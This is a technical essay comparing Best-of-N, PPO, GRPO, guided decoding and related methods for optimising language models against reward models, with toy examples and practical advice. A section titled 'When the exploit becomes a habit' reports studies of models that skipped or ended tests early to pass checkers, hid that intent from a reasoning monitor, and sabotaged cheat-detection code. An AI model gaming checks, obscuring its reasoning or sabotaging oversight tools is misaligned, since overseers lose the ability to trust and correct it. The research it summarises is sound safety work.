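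Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training falls so far short because it uses too few answers per prompt or because the rewards are poorly calibrated, but they leave the question open. Another likely reason is that a trained model has to handle every prompt with one set of weights, whereas Best-of-N runs a new search for each prompt.

Best-of-N's near-perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because at the far end of the curve the agreement partly results from the estimation method. When beta is very small, the estimate puts nearly all its weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, and Best-of-N with N = 10,000 also returns the best of 10,000. The KL estimate can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, which is almost exactly where the BeaverTails curve stops, so the true limit there may be higher. The middle of the curve is better evidence, because 1,000 and 10,000 samples gave nearly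 the same estimate over most of the range.

The models are also small and old, and approaching the limit at high KL took almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues themselves call impractical. Most importantly, the same reward model chose the answers and measured the gain, so the experiment shows how efficiently each method raises a score but not whether the answers got better.

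### A wrong reward on the toy prompt

The toy prompt shows how much a policy's reward can differ from its true quality. Suppose the reward model still gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, but B is the only good answer and C is really as worthless as A. The true quality of a policy is then the probability that it answers B.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Expected reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
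| Base model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, beta = 2 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Tilted, beta = 1 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Tilted, beta = 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 0.001 |

As either method optimises more strongly, the reward keeps rising, but quality rises and then collapses, which is called over-optimisation. Quality rises at first because mild optimisation mostly replaces A with B, then collapses because strong optimisation replaces B with C.

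The tilted policy at 0.52 nats gets a higher reward than Best-of-4 (1.26 against 1.21) but lower quality (0.36 against 0.53). Its quality is lower because it depends on the size of C's inflated score, while Best-of-N uses only the ranking of scores. With a different error in the reward model, the tilted policy could have the higher quality. Being closest to the reward limit is an advantage only if the reward tracks quality well enough.

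### Over-optimisation in practice

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

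With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one simple curve for Best-of-N and another for PPO:

Best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. A larger reward model mainly lowers b, which makes the peak later and higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the Best-of-N curve to data with N up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with N up to 60,000.

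The formulas also show how far optimization can go past the peak before the gain is lost. For Best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, it returns to the base model's level at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. For PPO, the KL divergence at which the gain reaches zero is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

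PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than Best-of-N to get the same change in reward, so both the gain and the damage appear at a higher KL. This doesn't make PPO safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO was worse at first and then reached a slightly higher peak.

The decline in quality requires reward-model errors that are larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring answers, like the score of C on the toy prompt. If the score were just true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality would never fall. Choosing high scores would also select for noise that raises the score, so quality would rise by only a fraction of the rise in score (half, if quality and noise had equal variances).

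Removing the reward model apparently doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't stop the decline in quality.

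The methods differ in how much they can raise the probability of a bad answer. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N samples, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. At N = 64, an exploit that the base model writes once in a million answers is returned at most 64 times in a million.

Iterative tuning raises this ceiling with every round, because each round builds on the last. On the toy prompt with the worthless C, one perfect round with four answers raises quality from 0.30 to 0.53, and a second lowers it to 0.19. One extra round can therefore reduce quality by more than all the earlier tuning raised it.

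Reward-guided decoding can reach a similar ceiling within a single answer. Choosing among four candidate sentences at each of 20 steps can make a particular answer up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely. Guidance can therefore find good answers that Best-of-N would almost never sample, but it can also find rare exploits of the reward model. Unreliable scores for unfinished text add to this risk. The gradient-based method SEA may be an example, since it raised accuracy in Lin and Zhang's tests but lowered the judge's ratings.

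PPO and GRPO can optimize the reward with no fixed ceiling, limited only by the KL penalty, the clipping and the length of the run. Two PPO runs went so far that their summaries lost the spaces between words.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, and that fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than none, but they found no clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

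√( min( log M, K ) )

The argument treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two bounds then apply to any policy, however it uses the data:

1. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, a policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM answers. That limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

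For a data set of 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, the second limit is about 3.6σ, and the two limits are equal when K is 6.4 nats. Moving the policy further than that can't help, because the data isn't enough to tell which direction is better. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the second limit by only 17%, to about 4.2σ, and justify another 2.3 nats. The exact figures depend on p, which nobody can measure directly, but in general the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

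The formula also fits experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and did better than alternatives in which quality grows faster with data. They tested only Best-of-N and tilting, so the result may not carry over to PPO or GRPO, which use KL less efficiently.

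### Is Best-of-N a good way to use a flawed reward model?

Two theoretical papers appear to give opposite answers to this question, even though they share an author, Adam Block.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by its root-mean-square error ε on the base model's answers. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the mean squared error on the returned answers is at most N × ε², and the average error is at most ε√N. With an ε of 0.1, the bound on the average error is 0.4 for 16 samples and 1.0 for 100.

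Too few samples cause a different loss, because a good answer may not be among them. That loss shrinks roughly as C/N, where C measures how much more likely good answers are under an ideal policy than under the base model. Adding the two terms gives

shortfall in quality ≲ C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. The best N is then about (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall at that N is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N avoids this rate in the worst case, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. For an ε of 0.01 and no other constants, that is 0.046 against 0.01.

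Their own method reaches the better rate by penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The target policy is

new(y) = base(y) × max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/s )

where s sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability now grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, so one badly inflated score does less damage. To sample from this policy, the software estimates λ from N answers and then accepts or rejects answers one at a time. On the toy prompt with s = 1, λ is −0.5 and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. If C is worthless, that gives a quality of 0.45, compared with at most 0.38 for any tilted policy. Once N is large enough, increasing it further doesn't weaken the guarantee.

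Huang and colleagues tested this pessimistic method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for six of the twelve combinations.

| Task and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
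| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K, ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU, OASST | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| MATH, LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| MATH, ARMO-RM | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 for the other tasks. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each case but kept N at 8,192, far more than a sensible user would choose with a poor scorer. The results show that pessimism protects against an excessive N, but they are much weaker evidence that it beats a well-chosen N.

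The second paper is by Sriraman and Block, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. It changes two assumptions:

- The measure of success is the win rate against the base model instead of average quality.
- The error of the reward model is the share of pairs of typical answers that it ranks in the wrong order. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but has no effect on the order, or on what Best-of-N returns.

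Under these assumptions, Sriraman and Block prove that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that works from samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. They also construct cases in which the chi-squared method does much worse.

The two results are compatible. Both papers find that too large an N does harm, and that a well-chosen N is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as with a checker. They differ in how they measure success. If a method makes 99 answers in 100 slightly better and the last one terrible, its win rate can be close to 99% even if average quality falls. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a writing assistant, where people compare drafts and a bad one does little harm. Average quality, which Huang and colleagues measure, fits better for medical advice or an agent that can delete files, because the size of the worst failures matters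 more there.

Sriraman and Block also offer a simpler safeguard, which is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top 1/M. On the toy prompt with M = 4, the top quarter of the base model's answers is 40% C and 60% B, so quality is about 0.60 for any large N, compared with 0.001 for plain Best-of-64. M still needs tuning, and the paper reports no experiments, but the rule is easy to add to an existing Best-of-N system.

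### Remedies for a flawed reward model

The most direct remedy is to optimize the reward less strongly, by using a smaller N, fewer rounds or a larger beta. A small beta magnifies errors in the scores of whole answers, just as it does in guided decoding. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the tilted policy multiplies an overrated answer's relative probability by exp(error/beta). For an error of 3 points, this factor is about 20 at beta = 1 and 400 at beta = 0.5.

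A larger beta may help no more than stopping training earlier, though. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given KL distance from the starting policy, but the gold score depended only on that distance. They warn that this result could depend on their settings, and most of their other runs used no penalty.

Another option is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the loss from using the ensemble instead of the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the models share. If each model has an independent error of 0.5 and a shared error of 0.3, the total error is 0.58 for one model, 0.39 for four and 0.33 for sixteen, and never falls below 0.3. Shared errors are likely when all the models start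 from the same language model or learn from the same comparisons. Earlier experiments found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it. Four reward models of 8 billion parameters also need 64 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for one.

Some shared errors come from the choice of which answers to compare. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. The Bradley-Terry loss then stays the same if the reward of every refusal rises by 10 points, so training doesn't determine which group scores higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give other examples, such as when answers that used a web search are compared only with each other. They argue for collecting data on how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better. Adding comparisons between the groups would be a simpler first step.

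Their theory also provides a way to test a reward model before using it. Draw answers from the base model, score them with the reward model, and have a trusted judge rate their quality. The gain in quality from perfect optimisation is

gain = Σ qᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ − average of qᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/beta)

where qᵢ is the judge's rating of answer i and rᵢ its reward. On the toy prompt with the worthless C, the gain is 0.08 at beta = 1 and −0.03 at beta = 0.5, so the test would reveal the problem without any training. It needs enough judged answers to include some of the rare, high-scoring ones, which is where the worst errors tend to be.

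*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) drops the single score. Its method compares every pair among N answers and chooses a mixture of answers that no other answer is expected to beat. This can handle circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the comparisons also come from a trained model, and the paper proves that the remaining error is proportional to that model's error, so the method needs accurate preference data just as much.

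### When the exploit becomes a habit

Comparisons at equal KL also leave out whether a method changes the model's weights. Best-of-N and reward-guided decoding leave the weights unchanged, so if they exploit a flaw in the scorer, replacing the scorer fixes the problem from the next query onwards. Training on the same scorer changes the weights, and what the model learns can affect its behavior on tasks where that scorer isn't used.

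A model can also exploit a reward that comes from a program checking correctness. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned to cheat while training on programming tasks. It found ways to end the test program early or skip the tests, so the checker recorded a success. The model could use these tricks throughout its training tasks because they didn't depend on the problem.

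A second model that read the first one's reasoning caught 95% of this cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers strongly penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to, which removed the evidence used to detect it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether such habits spread beyond the training tasks. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing a checker. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating,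 it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the bad behaviour persisted in agent tasks. Three other measures worked better:

- Preventing the cheating in the first place, for example by repairing the environments.
- Using more varied prompts in safety training, so that it covers agent tasks as well as chat.
- Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, which the paper calls inoculation prompting.

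Telling the model that it may cheat reduced misbehaviour on other tasks by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks. The likely explanation is that a model learns to ignore what people want in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. The instruction doesn't improve the solutions themselves, so the training environments still need repair.

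The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was possible, so the experiment shows that the spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. It is still a good reason to test models on tasks unlike their training tasks. A KL divergence measured on the training prompts can't reveal sabotage in a different kind of task, and the reward is even less useful because it rose the whole time.

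## Choosing a method and combining methods

The five methods have different requirements: access to the weights, enough queries to justify a training run, a scorer that works on unfinished text, or enough rollouts to average over. It is easier to start from which of these a project has than to ask which method is best in general.

### Seven questions in order

1. What access is there to the model? With samples only, the choice is Best-of-N. Reward-guided decoding also needs token probabilities, or an interface that can stop the model and resume it. The three training methods need the weights.
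2. Does the base model ever produce a good answer in N tries? If it never does, Best-of-N can't help, and training on the model's own answers has very little to learn from.
3. How many queries will there be? In the earlier example, training without a critic used less compute than Best-of-16 after about 100,000 queries. Far below that number, generation-time methods are the better choice.
4. Must the behaviour persist where others control decoding? Anyone who downloads released weights can run them without the reward model, so only training will do, however few queries there are.
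5. Does the target change by user or by week? A new scorer takes effect at the next query, while a new target for a trained model means a new run. If only part of the target changes, train on the stable part and guide the rest.
6. Is the reward model reliable on prefixes? If its scores for answers cut in half don't predict which ones end well, score only whole answers, which again means Best-of-N.
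7. Are rollouts long and costly? If they are, a critic usually repays its cost. If they are short and cheap, a group average is simpler and works about as well.

The second question is the hardest to answer, because whether a model "never" solves a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sample up to 256 answers to each problem and sort the problems by when the first correct answer appears: on the first attempt, by the 8th, by the 32nd, by the 256th, or not at all. Problems in the middle bands are the most useful for training.

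Best-of-N can often solve a problem that is still nearly useless for training. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 256 samples include a correct answer 72% of the time, but a training group of eight includes one only 4% of the time. Groups with no correct answer give GRPO no training signal.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model always fails, or only makes it succeed more often on problems it can already sometimes solve.

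*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with a checker, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Each base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

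A model can guess a number correctly in 128 tries, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on GSM8K. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in code, which is harder to pass by guessing. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

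The first replies argued that the training runs were too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL holds that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model did not solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also notes the criticism that many runs end after a few hundred steps. But simply continuing a run may not work. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), programming scores fell sharply during one extended run, and in other cases progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. The remedy was to reset the optimiser and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

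A different reply is that pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's answers and lower pass@256 on other problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from epoch 5 to epoch 20, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

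Despite that decline, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved after training, though more problems went from solved to unsolved. Chance could explain some of these changes, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% goes unsolved in 77% of sets of 256 attempts and can then be solved in the next set without any training. A second experiment is stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalising the wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

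Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, then ran GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that outside information, here the teacher's solutions, can help a model get past its limit, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can do so.

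The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model had solved. That difference could easily be chance, but questions with two independent searches gave the same split, and a split as uneven as the combined ten gains and two losses would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, gains and losses were equal. Training by imitating expert searches for the same questions reduced the number of questions solved in the dependent-search set from 77 to 73.

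In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of the base model on four interactive tasks as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank when the agents had few turns, and on some tasks it reversed. In the same situations, the trained model chose better actions than the base model only 47% of the time in a programming task and 43% in a grid puzzle. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better actions about two-thirds of the time, which indicates that much of what it had learned was how to recover from mistakes.

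These results are more compatible than the two sides of the dispute suggest. A language model gives every answer some probability, however small, so an answer can be "new" only in the sense that it has become likely enough to appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how ordinary improvement on individual steps can make this happen. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight, even though no single step is new.

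Studies of the models' internals leave the question open. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the output probabilities but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. Both can be right, since they examined different things.

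I think the evidence suggests that short runs on mathematics mostly make a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, and that it often loses some rare successes. Longer runs, training on failed problems, and tasks with many steps can help it solve new problems, but usually only if it already succeeds occasionally. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theory that supports this, showing that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired answers well. A team whose model fails all 256 attempts should therefore look for worked solutions, easier versions of the task or a stronger model before paying for a long run.

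### Training a model to imitate Best-of-N

To avoid generating N answers per query, several methods try to train a model whose single answers follow the Best-of-N distribution. Plain imitation of the winners, as in iterative tuning, is the simplest, but Amini and colleagues found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Three methods add more information:

- BOND, from Sessa and colleagues, combines imitation of the winners with a penalty on answers that Best-of-N would rarely return, and moves its reference forward as the policy improves.
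- BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, also uses the worst of the N answers. Under an exact Best-of-N policy, the log-ratio to the base model is higher for the best answer than for the worst by (N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) on average, or 5.5 nats for N = 4. The loss trains the model towards that gap while also imitating the best answer.
- Variational Best-of-N, Amini and colleagues' method, turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward.

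The derivation of the third method is short. With F⁻(y) again the share of the base model's answers that score below y, Amini and colleagues prove that their objective is at least

(N − 1) × average of log F⁻(y) − KL(policy ‖ base)

This method uses the usual penalised objective, with log F⁻ as the reward and a beta of 1/(N − 1). If no two answers tie, its optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by F⁻ to the power N − 1, which is exactly the Best-of-N policy. A larger N needs no extra samples because N is only a setting in the objective, but training requires estimating F⁻ in advance by sampling from the base model. Estimates from 250 samples per prompt were indistinguishable from those from 600, and even 32 samples gave competitive results.

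Amini and colleagues compared trained GPT-2 models on writing positive film reviews. They pooled the results from all the methods, kept those that no other result beat on both measures, and counted how many came from each method.

| Method | Share of best points, win rate and KL | Share of best points, reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
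| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-N itself still did better than all four. On summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the variational method clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but only matched it at 0.75 and 1. Imitation thus recovers part of the gain from Best-of-N with a sixteenth of the inference compute when N = 16, but a good deal of the gap remains.

### Training a model for use with Best-of-N

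If a team will run Best-of-N anyway, ordinary training can make its results worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5%. With four attempts, the trained model was only slightly better than the base model, at 84.6% against 83.8%. With eight, it was worse, at 86.6% against 88.2%, so a team with a perfect checker and eight samples per question would have done better without the training.

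Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, adapt the reward to the way people will use the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to each training prompt from the base model, and replace every reward by its rank u, the share of those answers that it beats.
2. Transform the rank to suit the generation-time procedure.
3. Train with PPO on the transformed rank.

The rank also connects this method to variational Best-of-N, since the two differ mainly in the transformation.

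| Use of the trained model | Reward for an answer of rank u |
|---|---|
| One answer that imitates Best-of-N | log u |
| One answer with the highest win rate | u |
| Best of four answers | exp(10u) |
| An attacker picks the worst of four | −exp(−10u) |

With exp(10u), the top tenth of the ranking counts for more than the other nine-tenths combined. This suits Best-of-4, where a poor answer does no harm if one of the other three is excellent. In the attacker's case the weighting is reversed, so training concentrates on removing the worst answers.

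The Best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best existing method on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summaries, and the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness was up to 5% higher. A larger model of the same family judged all three. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, ranking exaggerates differences that may be only noise when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good.

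For right-or-wrong tasks, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, change the weight of each problem instead. If the model solves a problem with probability p, N attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The derivative with respect to p,

weight = N × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

measures how much a small improvement would help. For N = 16, the weight is 7.4 at a success rate of 5% and 0.0005 at 50%, so training practically ignores problems that sixteen attempts will solve anyway. In GRPO, the software multiplies the advantages by this weight.

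Ousherovitch and Tewari first tested the idea in supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on competition mathematics. Using weights for N = 64 raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. A version for majority voting gained about two points, which is within the margin of error.

Multiplying GRPO's advantages by a weight can't help with groups that contain only wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' own method uses nearly the same weight, averaged over the uncertainty in p, but gives wrong answers a reward of −1 so that these groups still affect training. It was the only method in their comparison whose pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks. The most striking gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is three more problems out of 30.

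All these pass@k figures are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the samples. If the scorer is weak, a higher pass@64 doesn't justify a lower pass@1.

### Searching with PPO's critic

After PPO training, most teams keep the policy and delete the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use it to guide generation. The critic has an advantage over an ordinary reward model because it has learned to score unfinished text written by this very policy. For each new token, their search works as follows:

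1. From the current text, follow a path of possible next tokens, favouring those with high estimated value, high probability under the policy and few earlier visits.
2. At the first text the search has not yet examined, score it with the critic and add the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Use the score to update the value estimates of all the shorter texts along the path.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, then choose the next token according to how often the search visited each one.

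In a test on steering the tone of text, the search raised the success rate over ordinary sampling from the same policy by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text. Using the critic to choose the best of 50 complete answers gave little or no improvement. The search also reduced toxicity by 34% in another task and raised the win rate of chatbot answers in human evaluation by 5 points.

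The search is slow, however. With 20 repeats per token, a 500-token answer takes about 10,000 evaluations, mostly one after another. The results also come from small models and short texts. Critics trained on long reasoning can be poor at choosing the next step even when they predict the final reward well. A critic that received reference solutions during training cannot guide the search, because new questions come without them. Saving the critic takes almost no extra resources, so it is reasonable to keep it and test the search on a few hundred prompts.

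### Testing a reward model before training

Best-of-N is also a low-compute way to test a reward model before training, because it favors high-scoring answers, as training does, but doesn't change any weights. With 200 prompts and 64 answers to each, software can pick the highest-scoring answers for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and an independent judge needs to rate only those 800. The 12,800 samples are 2.5% of the number in the earlier example of a 500-step training run.

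If the judge's ratings rise up to N = 16 and then fall, the reward model is reliable only under mild optimisation. Reading the winning answers at N = 64 often shows why. For example, they may all be long or all flatter the user. If the judge also rates a random sample of the answers, the same data are enough for the reweighting test of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which estimates how much ideal training would gain at a given beta.

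Passing the rehearsal is necessary but not sufficient, because training can find exploits that are too rare to appear among 12,800 samples.

### A team with an API and 5,000 queries

This team can only request samples, so Best-of-N is the right choice. Even if it had access to the weights, 5,000 queries would be far too few to justify a training run.

A team should first draw 32 answers to each of 100 typical prompts and measure how often at least one is good. If that share is low, the money is better spent on a stronger model or a better prompt. If it is high, the team can use the same answers to test which scorer picks good ones and to find the number of answers per prompt (N) beyond which drawing more adds little, often 4 to 8.

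With a learned scorer and N = 8, the project needs to generate 40,000 answers. With a checker, the team can stop at the first answer that passes. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the limit is eight attempts per query, the team will need an average of about 2.5 attempts per query, or about 12,300 answers in total, and will solve 98% of the queries. I would not use guided decoding here even if the API returned token probabilities, because building a scorer for unfinished text would be a separate project.

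### A company with millions of short chats

If the company answers two million chats a month and rarely changes its policy on good answers, it should train the model. By the earlier estimate, the compute saved by not using Best-of-16 would equal the compute for one training run after about a day and a half, and for ten trial runs after about two weeks.

Short answers take little compute to sample, so the company can use large batches, which remove most of the critic's advantage. A group average is therefore enough. The main danger is the learned reward model, so the company should run the Best-of-N rehearsal first and repair the reward model if the judge's ratings fall early.

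The rehearsal also helps set the strength of training. If ratings peak at N = 16, training with log F⁻ as the reward and a beta of 1/15 targets the same policy. Amini and colleagues trained with PPO, but the reward is an ordinary score, so group averages should work too. If the scorer often gives nearly equal answers different ranks, the raw reward with a KL penalty is safer.

Best-of-16 remains the standard for judging the trained model, with an independent judge comparing the two. If the trained model falls well short, the company can still run Best-of-2 or Best-of-4 on it for the most sensitive topics. Using a separate scorer at generation time is also the quickest way to respond to a newly discovered problem.

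### A laboratory training an agent with few rollouts

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 20,000 hour-long agent runs. Batches of 2,048 runs would allow fewer than ten updates, while batches of 128 would allow 156. In Wei and colleagues' tests with terminal agents, PPO with a critic clearly did best at a batch size of 128, so the laboratory should use a critic and sample one run per task. It should pretrain the critic, keep GAE lambda close to 1, and give the critic the grading tests or reference solutions if they exist.

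Before the main training run, the laboratory should use a few hundred trial runs to find out which tasks the agent ever completes. Tasks it sometimes completes form the core of the training set. For tasks it never completes, a few demonstrations or a simpler version will probably teach it more than repeated failures. The laboratory should also search the successful runs for tricks that fool the checker, because an exploit learned in training can spread to other tasks.

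Developers also have to choose a limit on turns. Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained with plenty of turns could lose their advantage when they had few. Varying the limit during training, a method they call BudgetMix, improved results across limits and reduced the decline in the quality of single actions. The quality of single actions matters most when they can't be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a database, because being able to recover from mistakes helps little there.

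Once the agent is in use, Best-of-N over whole runs makes sense only if each run can have its own copy of the environment and a reliable test can be used to choose the best one. Software repair meets both conditions, because the agent can work on sixteen copies of the code and submit the one that passes, but booking a flight meets neither.
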